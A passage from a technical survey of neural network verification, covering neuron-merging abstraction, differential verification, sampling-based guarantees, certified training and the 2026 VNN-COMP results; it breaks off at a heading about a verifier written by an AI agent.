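*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds the surrogate by merging neurons. To illustrate this, we restrict both inputs of the running example to values between 0 and 1 and add a third neuron, c = ReLU(x₁ + 0.9x₂), so that y = a + b + c. The property to verify, y < 4.5, is true because y reaches at most 3.9, at x₁ = x₂ = 1.

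The merged neuron takes the largest of the three weights on each input. The weights on x₂ are 1, −1 and 0.9, so it becomes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Its outgoing weight is the sum of the old ones, which gives

y ≤ 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 6.

One neuron has replaced three, but the bound is too loose. A verifier would report the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the small network outputs 6. The original network outputs only 3.9 there, so the counterexample is spurious, and the method has to take a neuron back out of the merged group.

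To choose one, Elboher and colleagues multiply two differences between each neuron and the merged one: in their weights, and in their outputs at the spurious counterexample. The result is 0 for a, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for c and 2 × 2 = 4 for b. Taking b out gives

y ≤ 2 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 4,

which proves the property with two neurons instead of three. The full procedure is a loop:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
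2. Verify the small network. If the property holds there, it holds for the original.
3. Otherwise, run the original on the counterexample. If the original also breaks the property, the property is false.
4. If it does not, take a neuron out of its group and return to step 2.

The loop always ends, because after enough rounds no merged neurons are left. Any sound and complete verifier can do step 2.

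Taking the largest weight is safe only if the values coming into the neuron are never negative. The original example allows x₂ = −1, and with x₁ = 1 the merged neuron would then output 0 while b outputs 2. Deeper layers always have nonnegative inputs because they receive ReLU outputs, and a user can shift the network's own inputs so that their minimum is zero.

The rule also assumes that raising a neuron's output raises the network's output. In a deep network, a neuron may raise the output through some connections and lower it through others. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each neuron with up to four copies and divide its outgoing connections among them, so that each copy either only raises or only lowers the network's output. When copies that lower the output are merged, the merged neuron takes the smallest weight. Copying expands an ACAS Xu network from 300 neurons to as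 many as 1,200, but merging everything possible then leaves at most four per hidden layer, or 24 in all.

### What merging gained

Elboher and colleagues added the loop to Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved. The last column gives the average size of the network on which the loop returned a result. Sizes include input and output neurons, so the original network has 310.

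| Queries | Solved by Marabou | Solved with merging | Median time, Marabou | Median time, merging | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 |
| 900 robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 |

On the robustness queries, a very small network was often enough to decide the query almost immediately, but the loop failed on 88 queries that plain Marabou solved. This is probably because, when coarse networks don't suffice, the loop has to verify a series of increasingly large ones, and the last can be larger than the original. Running both versions in parallel would avoid most of these failures.

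The safety results are harder to explain, because merging neurons sped up verification a great deal even though the final networks were on average larger than the originals. Elboher and colleagues suggest that the larger networks were easier to verify because many of their neurons were still merged. This is plausible, but it means that a reduction in neuron count cannot account for the speedup.

Merging everything at the outset was almost always faster than stopping once the small network violated the property on some sample inputs, although they had also expected this more cautious start to work better. All these gains are relative to the version of Marabou available at the time, which was far slower on ACAS Xu than today's leading verifiers.

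Later methods choose which neurons to merge by comparing their outputs instead of their weights. *DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons whose outputs are similar on a dataset. To merge two neurons, it removes one and adds that neuron's outgoing weights to those of the neuron it keeps. This may change the network very little, but the two neurons' outputs may differ more on inputs outside the dataset, so a proof needs a separate error bound.

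*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) gets that bound from the computed range of each neuron's output. The method groups neurons whose outputs stay close to a common value throughout the region, replaces them with that constant, and adds the possible error to the next layer. For example, if a neuron's output stays between 0 and 0.05 and the next layer multiplies it by 2, the verifier can remove the neuron and add an unknown amount between 0 and 0.1 to the next layer. The method is sound and doesn't need to copy neurons. It should work best on small input regions, where many neurons barely change.

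Two papers from 2025 build on this kind of merging. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* combines it with recorded proofs, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses it to find a set of input features sufficient to guarantee a prediction. When the small network is too coarse, the second method restores some of the merged neurons, much as Elboher and colleagues do.

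### Incremental certificate learning

A verifier can also start with a coarse approximation and refine it without changing the network's size. In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, Gokavarapu (2025) proposes a verifier that first relaxes every unstable neuron. If the result is inconclusive, it treats a few neurons exactly and adds more as needed. It splits the problem only if that also fails.

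As it runs, the verifier stores facts for later use, each with a certificate that a separate program can check. Some are conflict clauses, and others combine the bounds from two branches. For example, if y is at most 0 on one half of a region and at most 1 on the other, it is at most 1 on the whole region. "Learning" here means storing such facts, and no part of the design learns from data.

Gokavarapu reports no experiments and releases no software. The paper contains proofs of soundness, a worked example with one input and two ReLUs, and a list of measurements that an evaluation should include. In the worked example, the plain relaxation already proves the property, so the example can't show whether the exact step or the stored facts save any work.

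The design also needs corrections before anyone builds it. As printed, the main algorithm returns "unknown" even after it has closed every case, though a shorter version in the same paper returns the right verdict. A remark in the paper would also let the verifier reuse combined bounds wherever the same expression occurs, which would be unsound. In the original running example, y is at most 1 when x₁ is at most 0 but reaches 2 elsewhere, so reusing the bound of 1 there would be wrong. Gokavarapu's rule for sharing facts forbids such reuse, so the remark is probably a mistake.

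Most parts of this design already exist in tested tools. Hybrid MILP treats selected neurons exactly, NeuralSAT and BICCOS learn from closed branches, and PICID derives clauses from proofs. Combining them may well be worthwhile, but there is no evidence yet that the design would verify larger networks.

### Proving that a surrogate is close enough

A surrogate can be any simpler function that stays close enough to the network, whether or not it was made by merging. Let f be the network's margin, the amount by which the correct class outscores another, and let g be a simpler function that imitates f. Suppose that f and g differ by at most 0.2 everywhere in the region, and that g is at least 0.3 there. Then f is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the correct class always wins. If they could differ by as much as 0.4, f could be as low as −0.1, and the bound on g would not prove that the correct class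 wins. The surrogate could, for example, be a small network trained by distillation, which means learning to imitate a larger one.

The hard part is proving the error limit. In the original running example, y equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the straight line g = x₁ + 0.5 differs from y by at most 0.5. Since g is at most 1.5, y is at most 2, which proves the property "y is below 2.5".

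But the verifier first has to prove the error bound of 0.5 by showing that y − x₁ stays between 0 and 1. To prove the upper limit, it needs the same three cases as an exact solver. Without splitting into cases, the linear bounds prove only that y lies between x₁ and x₁ + 2. The best surrogate is then x₁ + 1 with an error bound of 1, which gives y ≤ 3, the same bound that CROWN finds directly.

In general, a limit on the difference between f and g depends on both networks, so the solver has to handle all the neurons in both. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks can differ by more than a given amount is NP-complete, like ordinary verification.

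A surrogate can still save work if people reuse it, because once the limit is proved, they can check any number of properties in that region on the simpler model. The linear models of the taxiing controller are based on this idea, and the LinearizeNN benchmark checks their error margins.

### Comparing two similar networks

The error limit is much easier to prove when the two networks are nearly identical. This is common because engineers often compress a network by rounding its weights or by pruning, which removes connections or neurons. They then want to know how much the output can change.

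*ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates why ordinary verifiers give loose bounds on the difference between two networks' outputs. If one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, with x between −1 and 1, bounding them separately gives outputs within ±2.1 and ±2, so the difference could be up to ±4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which stays within ±0.1. The separate bounds are loose because they ignore that both networks receive the same x.

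ReluDiff avoids this by going through both networks in step and bounding the difference between each pair of matching neurons. If the matching weights are w and w′ and the incoming values are v and v′, then

wv − w′v′ = w(v − v′) + (w − w′)v′.

Both terms are small when the weights and the values are similar. The difference after a ReLU always lies between zero and the difference before it, so an unstable neuron adds an error no larger than the difference between the two networks at that neuron. In ordinary verification, the error grows with the neuron's whole range.

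As a simple test, Paulsen and colleagues compared a network with an identical copy of itself. Their tool, ReluDiff, proved in under a second that the outputs never differ by more than an arbitrarily small amount. Among existing verifiers, DeepPoly cannot prove this however long it runs, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff also proved 745 of 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and human activity recognition, while no other tool proved more than 413.

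*NeuroDiff* (2020) followed with tighter approximations of the difference. Teuber and colleagues then built VeryDiff, which writes each neuron's value, and each difference, as a linear expression in shared variables between −1 and 1. This keeps track of how errors in different neurons depend on one another. The table shows how many properties each tool proved for pairs of original and pruned networks:

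| Networks and property | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, outputs close | 150 | 121 | 110 |
| Digits, outputs close | 352 | 175 | 10 |
| Particle jets, same class when confident | 77 | 18 | not tested |

On the particle-jet networks, designed for use at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN on the properties that both proved. VeryDiff is weaker at finding counterexamples, and on the digit networks it found 62, compared with 110 for α,β-CROWN. It also splits only on inputs, so it is not complete.

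Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences doesn't help prove that two networks always choose the same class, and even slows the verifier down. In the earlier example, a difference of at most 0.2 can't change the class if f's margin is at least 0.3. But a property that covers every input includes those where f's margin is close to zero, and there even a tiny difference could change the class.

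They therefore require agreement only where the original network is confident. A confidence of 90% means that the top score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The pruned network then chooses the same class as long as none of these gaps shrinks by more than 2.2. Such a proof can cover a large part of the input space instead of a small neighbourhood around one example, but it does not cover inputs on which the original network is unsure.

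This method does not help much with the surrogates people would most like to use. It needs two networks with the same number of layers and similar weights, and Teuber and colleagues expect smaller speedups the more the weights differ. A tiny network trained to imitate a huge one would therefore be hard to compare with the original, even though it would be easy to verify. Pruned networks are easier to compare, but engineers usually intend to deploy the pruned network itself, so they could verify it directly.

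A verifier can reuse the structure of an existing proof for the original network. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, which starts from the tree of splits that worked for the original network, removes splits that achieved little, and recomputes the bounds for the new network. In one small example, this reduced the number of bound computations from nine to three.

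IVAN places no limit on how much the networks can differ. The choice of splits doesn't affect soundness, so an old tree that suits the new network badly only makes the proof slower. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the new network from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu.

### Guarantees from random samples

When no proof is feasible, a user can test the network on random inputs and calculate how common violations could be. If a share p of all inputs breaks the property, the chance that n independent samples all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 10,000 samples and p = 0.03%, that chance is about 5%, so if none of the samples breaks the property, the violating share is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The calculation works for any network of any size.

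A guarantee based on random samples doesn't rule out a rare violation that an adversary could look for. Suppose an image classifier fails only when 20 particular pixels are all in the upper half of their range. About one random image in a million meets this condition, so 10,000 samples would miss the failure about 99% of the time. An attacker who follows the network's gradients could raise all 20 pixels together.

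The percentage also depends on how the user draws the samples. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, assume that the distribution of the inputs is known or well modelled, and argue that random uncertainty often describes reality better than the worst case. This is reasonable for something like sensor noise, but not when someone chooses the inputs deliberately.

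Their surrogate is a simple shape, such as a ball or an ellipsoid, that stands in for the set of possible outputs. They run the network on random inputs, fit the shape around the resulting outputs, and check whether the whole shape is safe. With enough samples, the shape very probably contains all but a small, chosen share of the outputs. A shape that fits poorly can also include unsafe points that the network never outputs. If the outputs lie along a line, for example, a ball around them includes a lot of empty space.

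Conformal prediction is the current form of this approach. Suppose a program runs a network on 9,999 random inputs and records how far each output is from a simple prediction. If it draws one more input in the same way, each of the 10,000 inputs is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the new error exceeds all the recorded ones is therefore at most 1 in 10,000, regardless of the network's structure. This probability is an average over repeated draws of the whole sample, so after an unlucky sample, later errors can exceed the largest recorded one more often.

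Two entrants in the 2026 competition, NNV and its successor n2v, offer conformal methods alongside sound ones. NNV's developers say that their conformal method scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition's scoring has a single verdict for a property that holds, whether the tool proved it or inferred it from samples.

### Generative models in place of a camera

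Some properties are hard to write down. A driver might want a sign classifier to work in snow, but no simple formula describes the images that snow can produce. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a generative model to define such images. The model learns from data how images change with conditions such as fog or brightness. It produces an altered image from an original and a few control values. The verifier joins this generator to the classifier and checks every setting of the controls within a chosen range.

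Generators often end in S-shaped activation functions, which most verifiers handle poorly. Wu and colleagues use the same kind of loop as Elboher and colleagues. They start with a loose approximation of each curve and tighten it around each spurious counterexample the verifier returns.

Replacing pixels with a generator's inputs also makes the search space much smaller. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its five inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four values that vary the surroundings. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but with only five inputs a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Similarly, LinearizeNN joins a generator to the taxiing controller. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the scene.

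A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the training data contained no snow at night, the generator may not be able to produce such scenes, and the proof would not cover them. Even a good generator matches a real photograph only approximately. Wu and colleagues cite theoretical results that, under favourable conditions, a generated image very probably lies close to the real one. But the classifier could still fail on the real image unless the verifier also checks a neighbourhood around every generated image.

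The cGAN benchmark adds a further assumption, that a second trained network correctly estimates the distance shown in each image. A proof on this benchmark shows that the two networks are consistent about the distance, but not that the image is correct.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. They argue that failed proofs are still useful because a person can inspect the counterexample to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A successful proof allows no such check because it doesn't identify the images that the generator cannot produce.

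### When a surrogate is worth using

Surrogates are easiest to justify when the network itself is not the main difficulty. A generator lets people state properties about fog or snow that they could not otherwise specify, and an imperfect statement of the right property may be more useful than an exact proof of a less relevant one. A linear model with a proven error bound makes sense when an engineer has to analyse the same controller many times. Sampling is useful for networks that no verifier can handle, as long as the concern is random failure and not an attack.

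Bound propagation is a strong alternative to surrogates for proving ordinary properties of larger networks. The linear bounds that CROWN computes are a surrogate with a guaranteed error, and α,β-CROWN automatically fits them to each property and case. A separately trained surrogate has one fixed error limit for the whole region, and someone has to prove that limit first, usually with the same kind of verifier.

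Merging neurons avoids that extra proof and could in principle work with any verifier. But its best published results come from 300-neuron networks and an old version of Marabou. None of the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition mentions it. A convincing test would add merging to a current verifier and run it on networks with tens of thousands of neurons, with a limit on total time, including every round of refinement.

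## Training networks to be easier to verify

Engineers who can retrain a network may not need a surrogate. Certified training adjusts the weights so that the network has tighter bounds and fewer unstable neurons, and the verifier then checks the deployed network itself. This kind of training made one of Tjeng and colleagues' two small convolutional networks almost forty times as fast to verify as the other.

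### Interval bounds as a training loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. With two classes, the usual loss is ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the margin by which the correct class outscores the other. Adversarial training computes m on an attacked image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a range for every neuron over the whole region around the image, and then uses the smallest margin that those ranges allow. For one image, the numbers might be:

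| Margin used | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| On the original image | 2 | 0.13 |
| On the worst attack found | 1 | 0.31 |
| Lowest allowed by the intervals | −1 | 1.31 |

The true worst-case loss lies between the last two rows. Gradient descent can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by tightening its bounds, and the tighter bounds help the verifier.

To see how training tightens a bound, give the running example an adjustable weight t:

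y = ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂).

With t = 1, this is the original network. The true maximum of y is 2 for every t from 0 to 1, but the interval bound is 2 + 2t, so gradient descent on the bound shrinks t. At t = 0.2 the bound is 2.4, which proves y < 2.5 without splitting. The smaller weight can also make neurons stable. If x₁ lies between 0.3 and 1, the two sums can fall to −0.7 when t is 1, but they stay positive, at 0.1 or more, when t is 0.2.

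However, the new network computes a different function. At x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0.2. The new network's output barely depends on x₂, which lowers its accuracy if x₂ matters to the task.

Intervals are the loosest bounds in common use, yet they work best for training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to smoothness, because a loss based on tighter relaxations changes more abruptly as the weights change and is therefore harder to minimise.

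### Mixing in an adversarial loss

Training on interval bounds alone costs a lot of accuracy. MTL-IBP therefore takes a weighted average of two losses:

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

In the example above, α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.41. A related method, SABR, computes intervals over only a small box around the attacked image.

The mixed loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that a network is robust, and a verifier must still check it after training. That check now takes more computation. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) collected published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. When each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its full range, bounds without splitting proved the network robust on about 51% of images, and branch and bound, which adds splitting, raised this to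 63%. At 8/255, splitting added less than one percentage point.

Kaulen and colleagues also retuned the main methods with the same automated search, using 300 training runs for each method and radius. The table shows one good configuration of each. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves robustness. CROWN-IBP uses linear bounds for the output and intervals for the hidden layers.

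| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |

At 2/255, the newer methods improve on IBP, the oldest method in the table, by at least eight points in both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, they improve standard accuracy by about two points and leave certified accuracy essentially unchanged.

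All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best results on the test images, which they say is common in this field. When they chose settings using separate images instead, the results on the test images were worse in nearly every case.

### Penalties on unstable neurons

Training can also target unstable neurons. If a neuron's sum ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the region between the ReLU and its upper line is a triangle of area u × |l| / 2. A range from −2 to 2 gives an area of 2, while a range from −0.1 to 3.9 is just as wide but gives only about 0.2. A stable neuron has no such triangle, so a penalty on this area pushes each neuron's range to one side of zero.

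*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) is an early example of training for stability. A later method, IBP-R, combines adversarial training with a penalty on the area of the relaxation. In De Palma's tests on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, IBP-R reached 79.55% standard and 60.84% certified accuracy, compared with 79.87% and 63.21% for MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the two methods performed about equally at 1/255. De Palma left IBP-R out of the tests at 8/255 because it does much worse there, probably because a network full of stable neurons can still have a negative margin, whereas the interval loss acts directly on the margin.

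A separate penalty may also be partly redundant. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that certified training already produces networks with sparser activations and a less fragmented loss surface. Both findings are consistent with fewer neurons switching on and off within each region.

### How much further the same verifier gets

The effect of training is clearest in De Palma's comparison of two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained adversarially and the other with certified training. Both use the seven-layer CNN-7 architecture, and the same verifier spent up to 600 seconds on each image. For perturbations of up to 2/255, it proved the adversarially trained network robust on 1.2% of the first 500 test images and the other network on 64.4%. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the figures were 0% and 35.8%.

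This is also a gain in scale. On CIFAR-10, the first layer of CNN-7 has 65,536 neurons, more than VeriNet's whole network, and the radius of 2/255 is apparently four times the largest tested with VeriNet. Faster verifiers account for some of the progress since 2020, but they can't explain the gap between De Palma's two networks.

### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Certified training does not remove the need for a fast solver. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

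| Images and radius | Standard accuracy, CNN-7 | Standard accuracy, wide CNN-7 | Certified accuracy, CNN-7 | Certified accuracy, wide CNN-7 | Undecided, CNN-7 | Undecided, wide CNN-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 85.37% | 66.04% | 60.28% | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 57.74% | 35.49% | 34.60% | 1.34% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 41.89% | 27.81% | 28.35% | 2.36% | 4.01% |

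In total, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided, or about 5%. The timeouts alone took more than 830 hours.

At 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts and lowered certified accuracy by almost six points. These results don't show which network is more robust, because the undecided images may or may not be robust. The true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard one, where the upper figures assume that every undecided image is robust.

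At 8/255, widening made almost no difference to the number of timeouts, probably because training for this radius constrains the bounds so strongly that few images depend on splitting, as the earlier MTL-IBP results suggested. The network is easy to verify, but it misclassifies 43% of unaltered photographs.

Kaulen takes the timeouts as a reason to build better verifiers, since a more robust network is of little use if proving its robustness takes too long. Kaulen and colleagues also propose designing training methods that produce networks that are faster to verify. They found that cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds did not change their comparison of training methods, while the total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. A short limit is enough to rank training methods, but someone who needs a proof for a particular image may still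 need the longer one.

### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarial training produces more accurate networks than certified training does, and two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through distillation. In both, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, starts from a close relative of MTL-IBP called CC-IBP. It adds a penalty for the distance between the student's last hidden layer and the teacher's, taking into account both the attacked image and the student's interval bounds. The table shows standard accuracy, with the last column giving the share of the gap to the teacher that distillation closed:

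| Images and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% | 81.59% | 88.23% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% | 55.18% | 78.16% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% | 43.86% | 47.18% | 43% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.41% | 28.62% | 40.30% | 16% |

Certified accuracy rose too, by 0.6 to 1.2 points, except at 8/255, where the change was within the variation between runs.

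*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. Its method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds an ordinary interval loss. If the teacher gives one of two classes a 90% probability, the student matches it at a margin of about 2.2, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps rewarding larger margins. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% standard and 65.08% certified accuracy. Its standard accuracy was 9.5 points below its teacher's, and at 8/255 the gap was almost 20 points.

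When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, it certified 59.80% of images at 2/255, 5.4 points less than AD-CERT in the same test. De Palma's CC-Dist network certified 64.60%, so most of the gap with AD-CERT probably comes from the teacher or the settings.

Better tuning may help as much as a teacher. In Kaulen and colleagues' search, SABR reached 81.96% and 64.11% without a teacher, about the same as CC-Dist. The CNN-7 in the competition benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe only as trained with MTL-IBP, did better than both distillation methods at 2/255, with 83.54% and 66.04%. These comparisons are rough because the teams used different time limits and ways of choosing settings. De Palma's tests show that a teacher improves several methods under otherwise similar conditions, but it is unclear whether it would still help after an equally thorough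 search.

### Is it the right network?

One objection to certified training is that it verifies a different, less accurate network from the one people want to deploy. It also doesn't help users who cannot retrain an existing network. The replacement may not even be harder to attack. In De Palma's comparison at 2/255, the teacher classified 73.26% of images correctly under a strong set of attacks and the student only 70.71%. Someone who cared only about those attacks would choose the teacher, even though the verifier can prove hardly anything about it. However, the student's proofs cover attacks that nobody has thought of, while known attacks can miss errors, as Tjeng and colleagues found on digits, so the teacher's true figure could be lower.

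The usual defense of training networks for verifiability is that engineers can design a safety-critical system for proof from the start. Collins Aerospace, which contributed a benchmark to the competition, notes that certification authorities approve learned components for safety-critical aircraft functions only if developers use high-assurance design and verification methods. If an unverified network cannot be used on an aircraft, its extra accuracy is irrelevant, and the verified network should be compared with whatever system would otherwise do the job.

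This reply is convincing for small controllers. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark contains a drone controller whose developers planned from the start to verify its stability. They trained it together with a Lyapunov function, a measure that must keep falling as the drone settles into a stable state. In another benchmark, cersyve, networks act as safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, and the property covers every state within set limits. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The benchmark includes each certificate before and after fine-tuning, so the counterexamples may well come from the earlier versions, though Ladner and colleagues do not say so.

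The reply is much weaker for cameras. A classifier that gets 43% of ordinary photographs wrong would be no use in a vehicle, even with a proof. Designing for proof at that radius may require a different kind of network. SortNet's architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel. If each pixel changes by at most ε, the margin between two classes can shrink by at most 2ε, so a single run on the original image proves robustness whenever the margin is larger than 2ε. In the results Melis and colleagues collected, SortNet certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 35.84% for the best ReLU network, and its standard accuracy was about a point higher. At 2/255, SortNet certified 56.94%, compared with 65.08% for the best ReLU network. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at the larger radius. If so, a better teacher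 or a faster solver would not help much there.

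## How the tools compare in competition

Comparisons of verifiers in research papers are usually uneven, because developers know their own tool better than the tools they test it against. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020, reduces this problem. Each team submits its own tool with its own settings, and the organisers run all the tools on the same instances.

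### Rules and scoring

The organisers rent machines from Amazon, and each team picks one of three that cost the same. One has 64 processor cores and no GPU. The other two have a GPU and either 8 or 32 cores. In 2026, 10 of the 13 tools ran on the 32-core machine, including the top eight.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance. The limits within one benchmark are supposed to total at most six hours, but two of the 2026 benchmarks exceeded this, one with 15 hours. The average limit in the main part of the competition was 141 seconds. The results therefore show what a tool can settle in minutes, and a proof that takes a day counts as a failure.

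A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. It earns nothing for an undecided instance and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. Since 2025, tools have earned no bonus for speed within the time limit.

The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool on it gets 100. If the best tool has 600 points and another has 450, the second tool gets 75. A tool's final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Rescaling stops the largest benchmarks from deciding the result, but it makes some instances worth far more than others. When the best tool solves everything, each of the 12 instances of cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates, is worth 8.3 points, while each of the 1,080 instances of safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, is worth 0.09. Mistakes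 also lower the final score most in small benchmarks. A tool with 17 right answers and one wrong one on the 18 VGG-16 properties would keep 20 of its 170 points.

Participants vote on which benchmarks to use. Benchmarks with votes from at least half of the participants enter the regular track, and those with fewer votes enter the extended track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six with 245. According to the VNN-COMP website, proposers should generate their instances from a random seed, so that teams can prepare for the networks and the type of property but not for the exact inputs. Some benchmarks still use fixed instances, such as the 186 for ACAS Xu.

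### The 2026 results

The table gives the regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues, along with each tool's 2025 place if it competed that year. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Total solved | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | – |
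| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 6 |
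| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 | – |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances and Vibecheck 92%. After them comes a gap of 465 points. The tools differ much more in what they can prove than in the counterexamples they find. The eight highest-placed tools all found between 898 and 1,182 counterexamples, but their proofs range from 632 to 1,982.

The 94% is weak evidence of how large a network these tools can handle. SafeNLP makes up almost a third of the instances, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. SafeNLP and ACAS Xu together account for more than a third of the regular track, all of it on networks of 300 neurons or fewer. The much larger VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, accounts for 18 instances.

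The scores also favor tools that enter more benchmarks. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. It averaged 91 points on the 11 benchmarks it entered, compared with 98 for α,β-CROWN over all 24. PyRAT finished ahead of NeuralSAT because it entered every benchmark, while NeuralSAT entered 22 and averaged slightly more on them (78 points to PyRAT's 76). Such averages overstate the performance of a tool whose developers enter only the benchmarks that suit it, but Bright's seventh place understates its value to someone whose network it supports.

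### How far a basic tool gets

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately simple tool called SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients. If that fails, it computes bounds with CROWN and then tunes the slopes with α-CROWN. If the bounds are still inconclusive, it stops rather than splitting the problem into cases. It ran on the machine without a GPU.

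SuperSimple solved 1,551 instances, or 46%, by finding 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. α,β-CROWN solved 1,613 more instances, and proofs account for 1,438 of that difference. Splitting, cutting planes and years of engineering therefore matter mainly when the property is true. Some of the difference must have other causes, since SuperSimple had no GPU and took part in only 17 benchmarks by the organisers' count.

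The share of easy instances would probably have been higher if proposers had not removed many of them. The α,β-CROWN team filtered its CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks, which contain 600 instances, to exclude images that plain CROWN or a similar method could prove robust.

Kaulen intended SuperSimple partly as a test of the benchmarks. If it solves nearly all of a benchmark's instances, researchers can no longer use that benchmark to tell good verifiers from basic ones. SuperSimple is also a useful baseline for research papers. A new technique that helps only on instances SuperSimple can already solve may save time, but it does not extend what people can verify.

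### A verifier written by an AI agent

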